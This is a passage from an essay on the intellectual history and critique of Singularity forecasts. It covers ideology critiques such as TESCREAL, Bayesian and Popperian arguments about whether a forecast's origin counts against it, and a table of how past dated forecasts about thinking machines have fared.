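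The writer Scott Alexander has used this history to argue that the world was once heading for a singularity and could be again. In his account, people produced ideas, ideas produced food and wealth, and more food and wealth allowed more people, so growth fed on itself. The loop broke around 1960 because richer families were choosing to have fewer children. Machines replaced some of the missing workers but could not invent anything. He argues that AI systems that did research would restore the loop, because money would buy AI researchers directly and their discoveries would bring in more money.

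Alexander calls the idea very speculative, and it depends on AI that can do research without waiting for people. If such AI exists, the idea is the self-improvement argument applied to the whole economy. The old population curve supports the idea by showing that a loop of this kind can speed up growth for centuries, but it cannot show that machines will do what growing numbers of people did. The historical record is also disputed. Alexander thinks world output followed a single accelerating curve through the Industrial Revolution, while Yakovenko sees a sharp break in the population curve just before it. If there was one long curve, there is more reason to expect growth to return to it.

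### From the Cold War to the home computer

Computers gave the forecast its present form. In *Imaginary Futures* (2007), the media theorist Richard Barbrook traces the promise of thinking machines to Cold War America, and especially to the New York World's Fair of 1964. IBM, which had built computers for the country's air defences, used its pavilion there to introduce the machines to families as friendly helpers. Barbrook argues that displays of rockets, reactors and computers turned military technology into a promise of leisure and abundance. He visited the fair as a child and noticed forty years later that people were still promising the same future.

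Good belongs in this setting, having worked with Turing as a codebreaker in the Second World War and later for British signals intelligence. He opened his paper on the ultraintelligent machine by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon, and he imagined the machine as a large and costly installation.

By the time of Vinge and Kurzweil, the leading machine was the personal computer. Vinge taught in San Diego, and his *Omni* article came out in January 1983, the month in which *Time* named the computer "Machine of the Year" instead of choosing a Man of the Year. Fisher and Severini date the start of a self-conscious Singularity movement to the same period and attribute it partly to exponential trends people had noticed in hardware. Kurzweil had weaker ties to California, since he built his companies around Boston, but Singularity University, which he co-founded in 2008 to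 spread such ideas, had its campus in Silicon Valley.

The forecasts reflect the change in computers. Moravec and Kurzweil set their dates by how much computing power $1,000 would buy, roughly the price of a home computer. Good's machine was something a government or a large company might own, while Kurzweil expected ordinary people to merge with theirs. This difference is the best evidence for the second part of the historians' claim, because the self-improvement argument requires neither picture.

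The first part is less secure because the cases, though similar, are not the same forecast. Butler predicted superior machines but no runaway process. Adams predicted a runaway process, as did von Foerster and his colleagues, who were projecting human population, but neither forecast involved superior machines. Good was the first of them to combine the two ideas. Someone who looks for earlier versions of the Singularity will find parts of it in many places, as Geraci found parallels in scripture, and will be tempted to count each part as the whole forecast.

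Not every leading technology produces such a forecast. An essay in Palladium discusses a related prediction, that technology is about to destroy civilization, and lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. According to the essay, no one made such predictions in the first century of industrialization. In the late nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first popular version came after the First World War, when writers of all kinds began to warn that ever stronger weapons would end civilization. If that is right, the forecasts need both an impressive machine and a shock that ordinary people can feel. The essay adds that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the pattern.

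### A Singularity already behind us

Some critics argue that the forecast keeps returning because the Singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote that it was the Industrial Revolution and "was over by the close of 1918". He found the usual signs in that period. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. It transformed how people lived and thought, overcame the old limits of space and time, and tied human beings to machines. It also surrounded them with markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems that process information and always tend to expand. Shalizi describes these systems as "ceaselessly calculating" but not intelligent in the way that people are.

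The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar case in an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*. His mother was born in a small Kentucky town when a trip to the nearest city, thirty miles away, took a night by steamboat. She later flew to his wedding in New York in three hours and took a call from her daughter in Thailand. Bisson thinks the curve rose steeply in her lifetime and has been flattening into an S ever since, so that a modern airliner is a refinement of the propeller planes she knew. He also wrote that computers will never tell us anything we have not told them to. That claim looks weaker now that programs write working code for tasks nobody had spelled out in detail.

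Shalizi's list fits von Neumann's idea of the Singularity very well, since human affairs did not go on as before. It fits only half of today's definition, because change became too fast to foresee but no machine surpassed humans in general, and a market is a superhuman calculator only in a loose sense. The argument therefore shows that a society can go through such a rupture and carry on, but it doesn't rule out Good's intelligence explosion, because machines did not take over the design of machines in the Industrial Revolution.

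The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, builds on Shalizi's essay but drops the end date. He thinks we are still in the middle of a "Slow Singularity", in which mechanization, electrification, the computer and AI are successive stages. Each stage takes a long time because people have to rearrange their work and institutions, and they fight over who will benefit. Farrell calls AI a social technology, meaning that, like markets and bureaucracies, it is a way of organizing what people know. He takes this idea from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who pointed out that people have little capacity to process information and rely on outside arrangements to do it for them. A buyer, for example, can learn what she needs to know about the economy from a price, without studying the economy itself. Large language models condense a huge body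 of human writing in a comparable way. Farrell thinks the important question is how this will change relations among people, and that social scientists are not yet ready to answer it.

In Farrell's summary of their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, because organizations adapt slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the last century. They also doubt that machines could use superior intelligence to outwit everyone. In their view, forecasting human affairs is unlike chess, and trained teams of people with simple tools already do it nearly as well as anyone can. They do expect AI to have large and unpredictable effects, as cars and social media did, but Farrell complains that they say little about what those effects will be.

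The comparison with electricity is the most useful part of the historians' alternative because it offers a testable claim about speed. It is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, where a very capable system can go unused for years. It is weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own products at once and already use them for some of the work of building the next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bottlenecks outside the technology slow the development of powerful systems as well as their use, and that better technical design will not remove them. The self-improvement argument depends on whether they are right about development, and past adoption rates cannot settle that, because no earlier technology took part in its own design.

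### Early or mistaken

Defenders of the forecast can accept most of this history and still argue that Butler, Adams and von Foerster may have been early rather than deluded, because the acceleration they noticed was real. Yakovenko puts the human population at 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE and the growth time in that period at 2,800 years. By the late twentieth century it had fallen to a human lifetime or less. Adams's choice of coal also looks better now than his square roots do, since population and fossil fuel use rose closely together until 2000.

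The sceptics' record is no better. Adams recalled that two generations of educated people, including John Stuart Mill, had expected growth to level off into a stationary state. Many died still believing this while coal output kept doubling. A tally of failed forecasts used as evidence against the Singularity should include this one too, though how much such a tally can prove is a separate question.

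However, if a forecaster whose date has passed was merely early, as the defenders say, no date can ever prove the forecast wrong. Each of these writers also measured something specific, and neither coal power nor population kept growing at the same pace. They were early only if they were all tracking the same underlying process, which has since moved from coal and population to computing. Kurzweil assumes this kind of continuity when he lets one technology take over from another, but unlike vacuum tubes and transistors, dynamos and birth rates are not rival methods of doing the same job.

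Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, including how much of the past one should extrapolate from. The population record supports their conclusion, since it shows growth speeding up over twelve thousand years but slowing down over the last sixty.

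## The Singularity read as ideology

History shows that people keep making forecasts of this kind after earlier ones failed, but it does not explain why. Some critics argue that the forecast serves the people who make it. They treat the Singularity as an ideology, a set of ideas that helps a group gain or keep power by making its interests look like the natural course of events. In their account, the forecast attracts investment, makes the choices of a few companies look like fate, and shifts attention from the harm AI does now to a distant event.

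Critics who call the Singularity forecast an ideology have to show how its benefits to believers sustain their belief, since many beliefs are convenient for someone but survive for other reasons. The critics don't have to show that anyone is lying, because people can sincerely believe an ideology that benefits them.

### The Californian Ideology

Barbrook had made an early version of this argument with Andy Cameron in "The Californian Ideology" (1995), an essay about the culture of the young internet industry. They described a mixture of free-market economics and hippie ideas about personal freedom, joined by a faith that information technology would set everyone free. This suited well-paid engineers and entrepreneurs, who could get rich and still think of themselves as rebels. It also implied that governments should not interfere, because technology would bring freedom without them.

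Barbrook and Cameron's main evidence was the industry's own history, which contradicted its beliefs. American taxpayers had paid for much of the early development of computers and the internet, and the French government had put millions of people online with its Minitel terminals before most Americans had heard of the web. This is good evidence that the belief was both wrong and convenient for the industry. The essay already treated the dream of a "post-human" future as class privilege in biological form, although it was not about the Singularity.

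### The TESCREAL bundle

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. They trace the goal to seven overlapping movements. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, dates their acronym to 2023 and spells it out:

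- **T**ranshumanism, whose name Huxley popularized;
- **E**xtropianism, a libertarian branch of transhumanism that grew up in California around 1990;
- **S**ingularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should help to bring it about;
- **C**osmism, in its modern form the hope that humans and their machines will spread through the universe and remake it;
- **R**ationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason better;
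- **E**ffective **A**ltruism, which uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good;
- **L**ongtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority of our time.

Gebru and Torres argue that people in these movements expect AGI to bring utopia, and that rich believers pay for the research. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their paper, mocks the seven-trillion-dollar price it attributes to Altman. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a machine built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test one meant to do everything. In their view, the utopian goal therefore protects AGI's builders from ordinary safety standards, while other people bear the harm.

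Their most controversial claim is that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Part of the evidence is that Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Another part is that eugenicists also ranked people by intelligence and expected that raising it would make the world better. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, among the threats to humanity's future, though he expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant.

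Evidence about funding supports their mechanism better than evidence about eugenics does. The investor Peter Thiel gave early funding both to Yudkowsky's institute and to DeepMind, whose founders met him through the institute's Singularity conference. This is a documented route from belief to research. The link to eugenics is real for Huxley but much weaker for AGI. Good's argument does not involve human breeding, and a company can want a machine that does any job simply to sell its labour.

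In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The doubt is reasonable, because the label covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people like Yudkowsky who want governments to stop everyone from building it. Gebru and Torres can reply that both camps believe AGI will decide humanity's future, but the label still would not predict whether someone will help build AGI or oppose it.

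The political theorist Apolline Taillandier, who studies transhumanist thought from the 1980s onward, also finds more than one kind of politics in it. The extropians expected boundless expansion through free markets and technology and saw the state as an obstacle. Bostrom and others later turned to threats that could wipe out humanity, which gave them reasons to want public oversight and international coordination. Taillandier reads these stories about the future as political arguments about who should control technology. Her evidence from the transhumanists' own writings supports the claim that the forecast has political content. But the politics changed a great deal while the expected machine stayed much the same, so it is hard to attribute the forecast to any one political interest.

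The forecast has also attracted people on the left, including the communist Bernal. In *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on science fiction, Stephens (2015) argues that the Singularity often stands for late capitalism, with financial derivatives acting as inhuman agents. But he also finds it resembles classical Marxism, in which history leads to a final utopia.

### Investment, fate and distraction

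In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, argues that the forecast benefits AI companies because a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can escape the usual business tests. He thinks this explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI and why some estimates valued OpenAI at $500 billion before it had shown a steady path to profit. Altman's declaration that the Singularity had begun fits this argument, since OpenAI was raising money at record valuations in 2026. But Microsoft also got models it could build into its own products, as O'Sullivan notes, so an investor with no interest in superintelligence might have made the same deal.

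O'Sullivan's second claim is that talk of inevitability hides decisions. When executives say that AGI is coming whether people like it or not, listeners stop asking who is paying for it and whether anyone should build it. He also notes that for decades people have predicted that human-level AI is five to twenty years away. A date that close justifies investment now but leaves years before anyone has to answer for the prediction. This is a shrewd explanation of why the date keeps moving, but it does not fit Altman's declaration, which was about the present, so critics could test it immediately, as Marcus did.

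The third claim is that the forecast distracts people from present harms. O'Sullivan's examples include warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and poorly paid moderators who look at violent images to train filters. He also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned discrimination and labour but put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models, and the British government's task force on extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act fits the claim less well, as he partly concedes. It has a section on the risks of large models, but much of the law concerns present uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

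In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. They showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more whichever headlines they read. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that such warnings are a distraction, but it leaves open whether the forecast diverts research money or officials' time, which are more limited than public concern.

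O'Sullivan's last piece of evidence is that OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with capital. The outcome supports him, but the board's willingness to put a very valuable company at risk is hard to explain if everyone in charge was using the company's mission as a sales pitch.

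### Corporate sovereignty and fetishism

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argues that the effort to build general AI could bring corporations more than investment, because it helps them become sovereign. They would then hold the highest power in society without needing a state to grant it. At present, a corporation exists because the law creates it. Following the scholar Joshua Barkan, Davis argues that the law gives corporations the rights of citizens without the matching duties, which lets them undermine the states that created them.

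Davis defines the Singularity as the total merger of human minds with machines, and in this argument it is a promise of immortality. A corporation already outlives its members, and executives who merged with its computers could keep their wealth and control instead of leaving them to the next generation. Income from the networks that people need for work and social life pays for AI research.

Davis argues that technology leaders want to escape both death and the state. For the first claim, he cites Calico, a company that the head of Google's investment arm founded in 2013 to "solve" death. For the second, he cites Google's barges, Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any country's waters, and research on private city-states funded by Google's co-founder Larry Page. Later events weakened this second set of examples. Google said its barges were meant as showrooms for new technology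 and soon abandoned them, and Thiel said in 2017 that floating cities were still far off. Some very rich men clearly want longer lives and fewer rules, but Davis shows no project that joins the two wishes in the way his theory requires. He calls the outcome "a possibility, not a probability". His point about networks is more convincing, because companies can gain great power over daily life even if no one becomes immortal.

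Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* asks why the computer that "wakes up" came to define the Singularity, when another of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, closer links between people and computers, best describes what has happened since 1993. The essay explains this with Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, the tendency to see relations between people as properties of things. A language model connects its users with the many people whose writing went into it, but the users see an agent that follows its own course and feel they have to adapt to it.

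This version of the explanation does not require deception. According to the essay, technology leaders seem to believe the story passionately, while the public is much less enthusiastic. That difference is a problem for the explanation, because if fetishism comes from living under capitalism, ordinary people should be as prone to it as executives. The essay also overstates how completely the machine has replaced Vinge's other routes, since Kurzweil still puts the merger of people and computers at the centre of his Singularity.

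### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, hours after a lunch with technology executives, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the capabilities of the newest systems as the reason for the change, but the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so it could include a program that recommends films.

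The law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes very little for now, because it alters no statute, puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties. It does give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Trump has gone further in his own posts, writing on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY". *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), in International Business Times UK, reports that on 27 October he promised to ban the old term in all relevant documents "and everything else".

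Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says developers have every interest in such names but that this one is "just marketing".

The order clearly shows interests shaping the language of AI, but promoting the word is different from promoting the forecast. Trump complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and the order praises systems that "amplify human ingenuity" without mentioning machines escaping human control. If officials call today's chatbots superintelligent, they will need another word for the machine that Good described. The renaming supports the critics' view of how powerful people use this vocabulary,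 but it does little to explain why anyone expects a Singularity.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Good had no product to sell when he described the intelligence explosion. He had claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but in 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023, at 75, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development, though many of them probably hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

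The critics answer that warnings also advertise power. O'Sullivan argues that people who warn of extinction while building the technology make themselves look like the only ones who can protect everyone else from it. This argument fits Altman and Musk, who have done both. It may partly fit the employees, because rules on the pace of development could protect the leading companies from new rivals. It fits Hinton poorly, because he left a company that his warnings might have advertised, and it does not fit Good at all.

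A determined critic can still find a self-interested motive in every case. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Hinton became more famous, and Yudkowsky's institute depends on donations. But a critic who treats optimism as a bid for investment and alarm as a boast could presumably also treat a company's silence as an attempt to hide something from regulators. If the same account can explain optimism, alarm and silence, none of them is evidence for it.

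To be testable, the account has to predict who will say what. It should predict, for instance, that researchers with shares in AI companies expect superintelligence sooner than equally well-informed researchers without them. If the two groups gave the same answers, that would count against it. It should also predict that people change their forecasts when their interests change. Hinton kept warning after he left Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

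Costly decisions by companies are harder to interpret. OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model at the last minute over safety concerns, according to a headline in Business Today. Such a decision may be a sacrifice, or the company may expect an accident to cost it more than the delay. A company would provide stronger evidence against the critics' account by accepting lasting losses, or by supporting binding rules that hurt it more than its rivals.

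Commercial interest explains well how the forecast got from science fiction and mailing lists into company boardrooms, but not why people found it convincing in the forty years before there was much money in it. Good published his argument in the 1960s and Vinge took up the theme in the 1980s, but investors such as Thiel did not put much money behind it until the 2000s. O'Sullivan traces the idea's background to Cold War strategists, but the government paid them to think about nuclear war, not machines that redesign themselves.

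## Does a forecast's origin count against it?

Critics say the forecast resembles a religion, returns with each leading technology and makes some people rich. Defenders can accept all of this and still ask what it has to do with whether machines will surpass humans. They accuse the critics of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. August Kekulé, for example, said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, regardless of how he thought of it.

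Some critics avoid the charge by not asking whether the forecast is true. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that people who ask whether Kurzweil's picture is accurate misunderstand prophecy. The essay treats the Singularity like a science-fiction novel, which can show readers what its creators and admirers think about human beings. That is a reasonable way to read Kurzweil, but it doesn't affect how likely his forecast is to be true. Critics who want to show that the forecast is less likely have to connect the belief's origin with its truth.

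### What an announcement is worth

The critics' best attempt to count a forecast's origin against it is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but the hands would be in the same place at any hour. Similarly, if people would announce the end of the age whether or not it was near, their announcement is no evidence that it is near.

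A small example shows how much this proves. Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that the Singularity is near. She then hears confident, well-informed people announce it. Let a be the chance that they would announce it if it were near, and b the chance that they would announce it if it were not. By Bayes's theorem, her new estimate should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b).

| a | b | Maria's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
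| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the debunking argument succeeds completely, so the announcement is no evidence for or against a Singularity, and Maria's estimate stays at 10%. Her estimate would fall only if people were more likely to announce a Singularity when none was coming than when one was.

Now suppose Maria also sees a measurement of how fast machines are taking over the design of machines, and that this result is four times as likely if the Singularity is near as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, whatever the announcers' motives were. The debunking argument removes the announcement's value as evidence but doesn't affect the arguments and data behind it.

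A forecast's origin is not always easy to separate from the evidence for it, because some of the evidence consists of other people's opinions. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts when he wrote that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys gave the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil a more respectable source. In the more recent round, only 31% of the people approached replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. The respondents could still be right, but if they took their expectations from the same few books, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently.

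The critics also have to show that people would make the announcement in either case. The long history of such forecasts supports them, but people began to declare that the Singularity had arrived only when AI systems were doing work that had recently seemed far off. If announcements depend even partly on what machines can do, the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last.

### Which past cases count

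Critics can also argue from a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which they estimate the odds of a new one. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, something that has failed to happen n times in a row has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening the next time. After fifty false announcements of the end of the age, the fifty-first would have a 1/52 chance, or about 2%, of being right. But it is hard to decide which cases belong in the reference class.

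Palladium separates two groups that critics often combine. Christian millenarian movements expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while modern predictions of doom expect technology to destroy civilization. Kurzweil expects technology to bring a utopia, so he fits neither group exactly. Past predictions can also be hard to score. Between the world wars, some writers correctly predicted air raids on cities but wrongly expected them to end civilization. A list of past predictions can never include a correct prediction that everyone will die, because no one would be left to compile it.

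Other critics compare the Singularity with technological forecasts. Pinker, quoted in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (Perone, 2017), lists the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars that he heard about as a child and never saw. A defender could point to forecasts that came true, such as aircraft, Moon landings and video calls. The Singularity looks more likely when compared with technological forecasts than with predicted apocalypses, though how much more likely depends on whose forecasts one counts.

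In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report on the Singularity, the economist Robin Hanson chose a much more favourable reference class, past jumps in the growth rate of the human economy. He estimated that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause.

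Two jumps are very few to generalize from, and they may not have been separate. If growth followed the single accelerating curve that Scott Alexander describes in *1960*, both were part of one long acceleration. Hanson's list also includes only jumps that happened, just as a list of failed prophecies includes only failures.

Hanson also counts something different from what the critics count. He counts changes in the world, including farming, which nobody forecast as far as anyone knows. The critics count forecasts, which helps us judge how far to trust forecasters. Someone can therefore consistently think that forecasters are unreliable and that another jump is quite possible.

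### Popper against laws of history

Popper objected to the kind of claim historicists make, so his objection does not depend on how many of their predictions failed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought that scientists mostly make conditional predictions, which say that if one thing happens, another will follow. Historicists take as their model the unconditional predictions astronomers make about eclipses. Astronomers work these out from general laws and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. They can do this far in advance only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and a modern society is none of these.

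Popper also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A law applies wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about what has happened in one place over one period, and it can stop or reverse when conditions change. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that people can make practical use of them, but he argued that a trend needs explaining, so nobody can base an unconditional prediction on it. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, he called the evolution of life, or of a human society, "a unique historical process". A description of such a process is a single historical statement, and there is no second history to test it on. According to Novack, in *Understanding History*, Popper told a philosophy congress in Amsterdam in 1948 that "there exists no law of evolution".

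By 1957 he believed that he had refuted historicism outright. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, and no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for doing so.

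The argument depends on its second step. People cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because if they knew it, they would already have discovered it. Anyone who understood in 1957 how the internet would work would have had the idea then. Popper admitted that this was not a strict proof, and later published an argument that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results.

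But people can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. For decades chip engineers planned for the next doubling of transistor counts before they had worked out how to achieve it. Popper's argument is therefore strong against claims to know what people will discover, but much weaker against estimates of how fast a well-measured field will advance.

### What survives Popper's objections

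Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is open to Popper's objections. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes him as offering the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Fisher and Severini add that he extends it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, and that he calls the Singularity our "destiny". He takes a trend from a single history, treats it as a law, and uses it to predict unconditionally how knowledge will grow. Perone makes a similar complaint, though he finds Kurzweil's predictions valuable and objects only to giving them scientific status. Horner, in *Googling the Future*, goes further and argues that the only rational response to futurism is profound scepticism, because its problems go deeper than poor technique and evidence. Popper's objections still allow conditional forecasts, such as that if computing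 keeps getting cheaper at the present rate, $1,000 will buy a certain speed by a certain year. Kurzweil's computing chart can therefore be useful even if accelerating returns are not a law.

Most of the criticism does not apply to the self-improvement argument, because the argument is conditional and Chalmers lists what could prevent an intelligence explosion. The conditional claim may still be false, depending on the returns to research. His premise that people will create AI within centuries is more open to the criticism, because in 2010 it amounted to predicting a discovery.

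Popper distinguished prophecy, such as a forecast that a typhoon is coming, from technological prediction, such as an engineer's account of how to build a shelter that can withstand one. The philosopher Mark Silcox applied this distinction to Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a chapter of Dainton, Slocombe and Tanyi's *Minding the Future* (2021). He places speculation about the Singularity on the border between the two. The Singularity would be a product of human ingenuity, which makes it a matter for engineers, but it would also expose the permanent limits of human reason.

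Silcox opens with the last page of *Last and First Men*, Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel about the whole future of humanity. The human race is about to die out without having understood the universe, and Silcox asks whether Stapledon is hinting that a complete and coherent history of our species could only be fiction. He then looks at stories by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling in which people live alongside machines far cleverer than they are. He concludes that imagining such a life requires us to doubt our understanding of our own history even more than Popper did. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's detailed accounts of life after the Singularity. It is less of a problem for Vinge, who already held that nobody can predict what that life would be like, and it does not make the arrival of such machines any less likely.

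### Can anyone measure the disagreement?

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society transformationalists, and divide both them and the sceptics into strong and weak camps.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely, provided that trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
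| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology over the long term (Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu) | People can forecast it, but the transformationalists use the wrong curve (Modis) |

Boden was a philosopher of cognitive science. Acemoglu, an economist, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Popper's objections support the strong sceptics. They count against Modis as well as Kurzweil, because both treat one curve as a law of growth.

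According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, whether openly or by assumption:

1. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they know if they had succeeded?
2. How long a period of history should a forecaster draw on, and how far ahead can anyone predict?
3. Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or slow down?

For the last question, they compare the growth of bottlenecks, B, with the growth of innovations, I. An innovation raises the general level of technology and can break a bottleneck, but new bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them both require an ever higher level of technology. If B is greater than I, progress stagnates, and if the two are equal, it continues steadily. If I is greater, each innovation makes the next one easier, leading to a Singularity.

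Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, as evidence that bottlenecks may be prevailing. They say that transformationalists would expect it to double. But the self-improvement loop can run away even while productivity falls, as long as it falls slowly enough.

Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions. That claim is now too strong for the question about progress. Nobody could observe the loop that Good described while people did all the research on AI. AI systems now do part of that research, so economists can try to measure how much of the work machines contribute and how much more effort each further gain takes. Comparing B with I would then mean estimating a number, at least for software.

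The Singularity requires only that machines do work that takes intelligence, and people can check whether they do. It does not require machines to really understand anything. The philosopher John Searle and others doubt that a machine ever could, and no benchmark will settle that. Sceptics also make testable claims about the work itself. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that where nobody has good information about what counts as success, an AI will mostly learn from what people do and so will not outperform them.

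How long a trend will last is the hardest thing to measure. Five years of excellent data do not show whether it will continue for another five or another fifty, so forecasters have to judge which conditions will persist. Fisher and Severini are right that this judgement takes more than technical knowledge. But insurers and climate scientists make the same kind of judgement, and better data still improves their forecasts.

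### The sceptics have origins too

Each side already attributes the other's views to its motives. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses pessimists about AI as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. Hinton thinks mood separates optimists from pessimists, and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

The debunking argument applies equally to people who expect no Singularity. Modis says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, so he would be likely to find one in the computing data whether or not it was there. University researchers have long avoided questions about very long periods of history, so their silence about the Singularity is weak evidence about its chances. If a sceptic would deny that the Singularity was near whether or not it was, Maria should leave her estimate at 10% after the denial, as she did after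 the worthless announcement.

Popper wrote much of his attack on historicism in New Zealand during the Second World War, after leaving Austria to escape the Nazis. He dedicated the book to people who had died because of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". The Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse quotes this dedication in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959) and argues that Popper's case is in the end political. Marcuse may have been right about Popper's motive, but the difference between a law and a trend does not depend on it.

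Fisher and Severini recommend that governments and companies listen to more philosophers of history and political theorists. Fisher teaches in a department of government, so the advice would give people in his own field more influence. That is no reason to reject it, and the way to test it is to see whether these philosophers and theorists forecast better than engineers.

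## How dated forecasts have fared

Once a forecast's date has passed, checking it is easier than establishing the forecaster's motives. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts about thinking machines and how they stood in December 2026. It omits the dates that Adams and von Foerster calculated, because those did not concern machines.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
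| Turing | 1950 | a computer fools judges 30% of the time in five-minute conversations | about 2000 | late, met by 2025 |
| Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | late, met in 1997 |
| Simon | 1965 | machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | failed |
| Good | 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | failed |
| Kurzweil | 1980s | a computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | met in 1997 |
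| Moravec | 1988 | a $10,000 computer matches the brain's 10¹³ operations a second | 2020 or 2030 | met by 2020 |
| Vinge | 1993 | superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | the Singularity | 2021 | failed |
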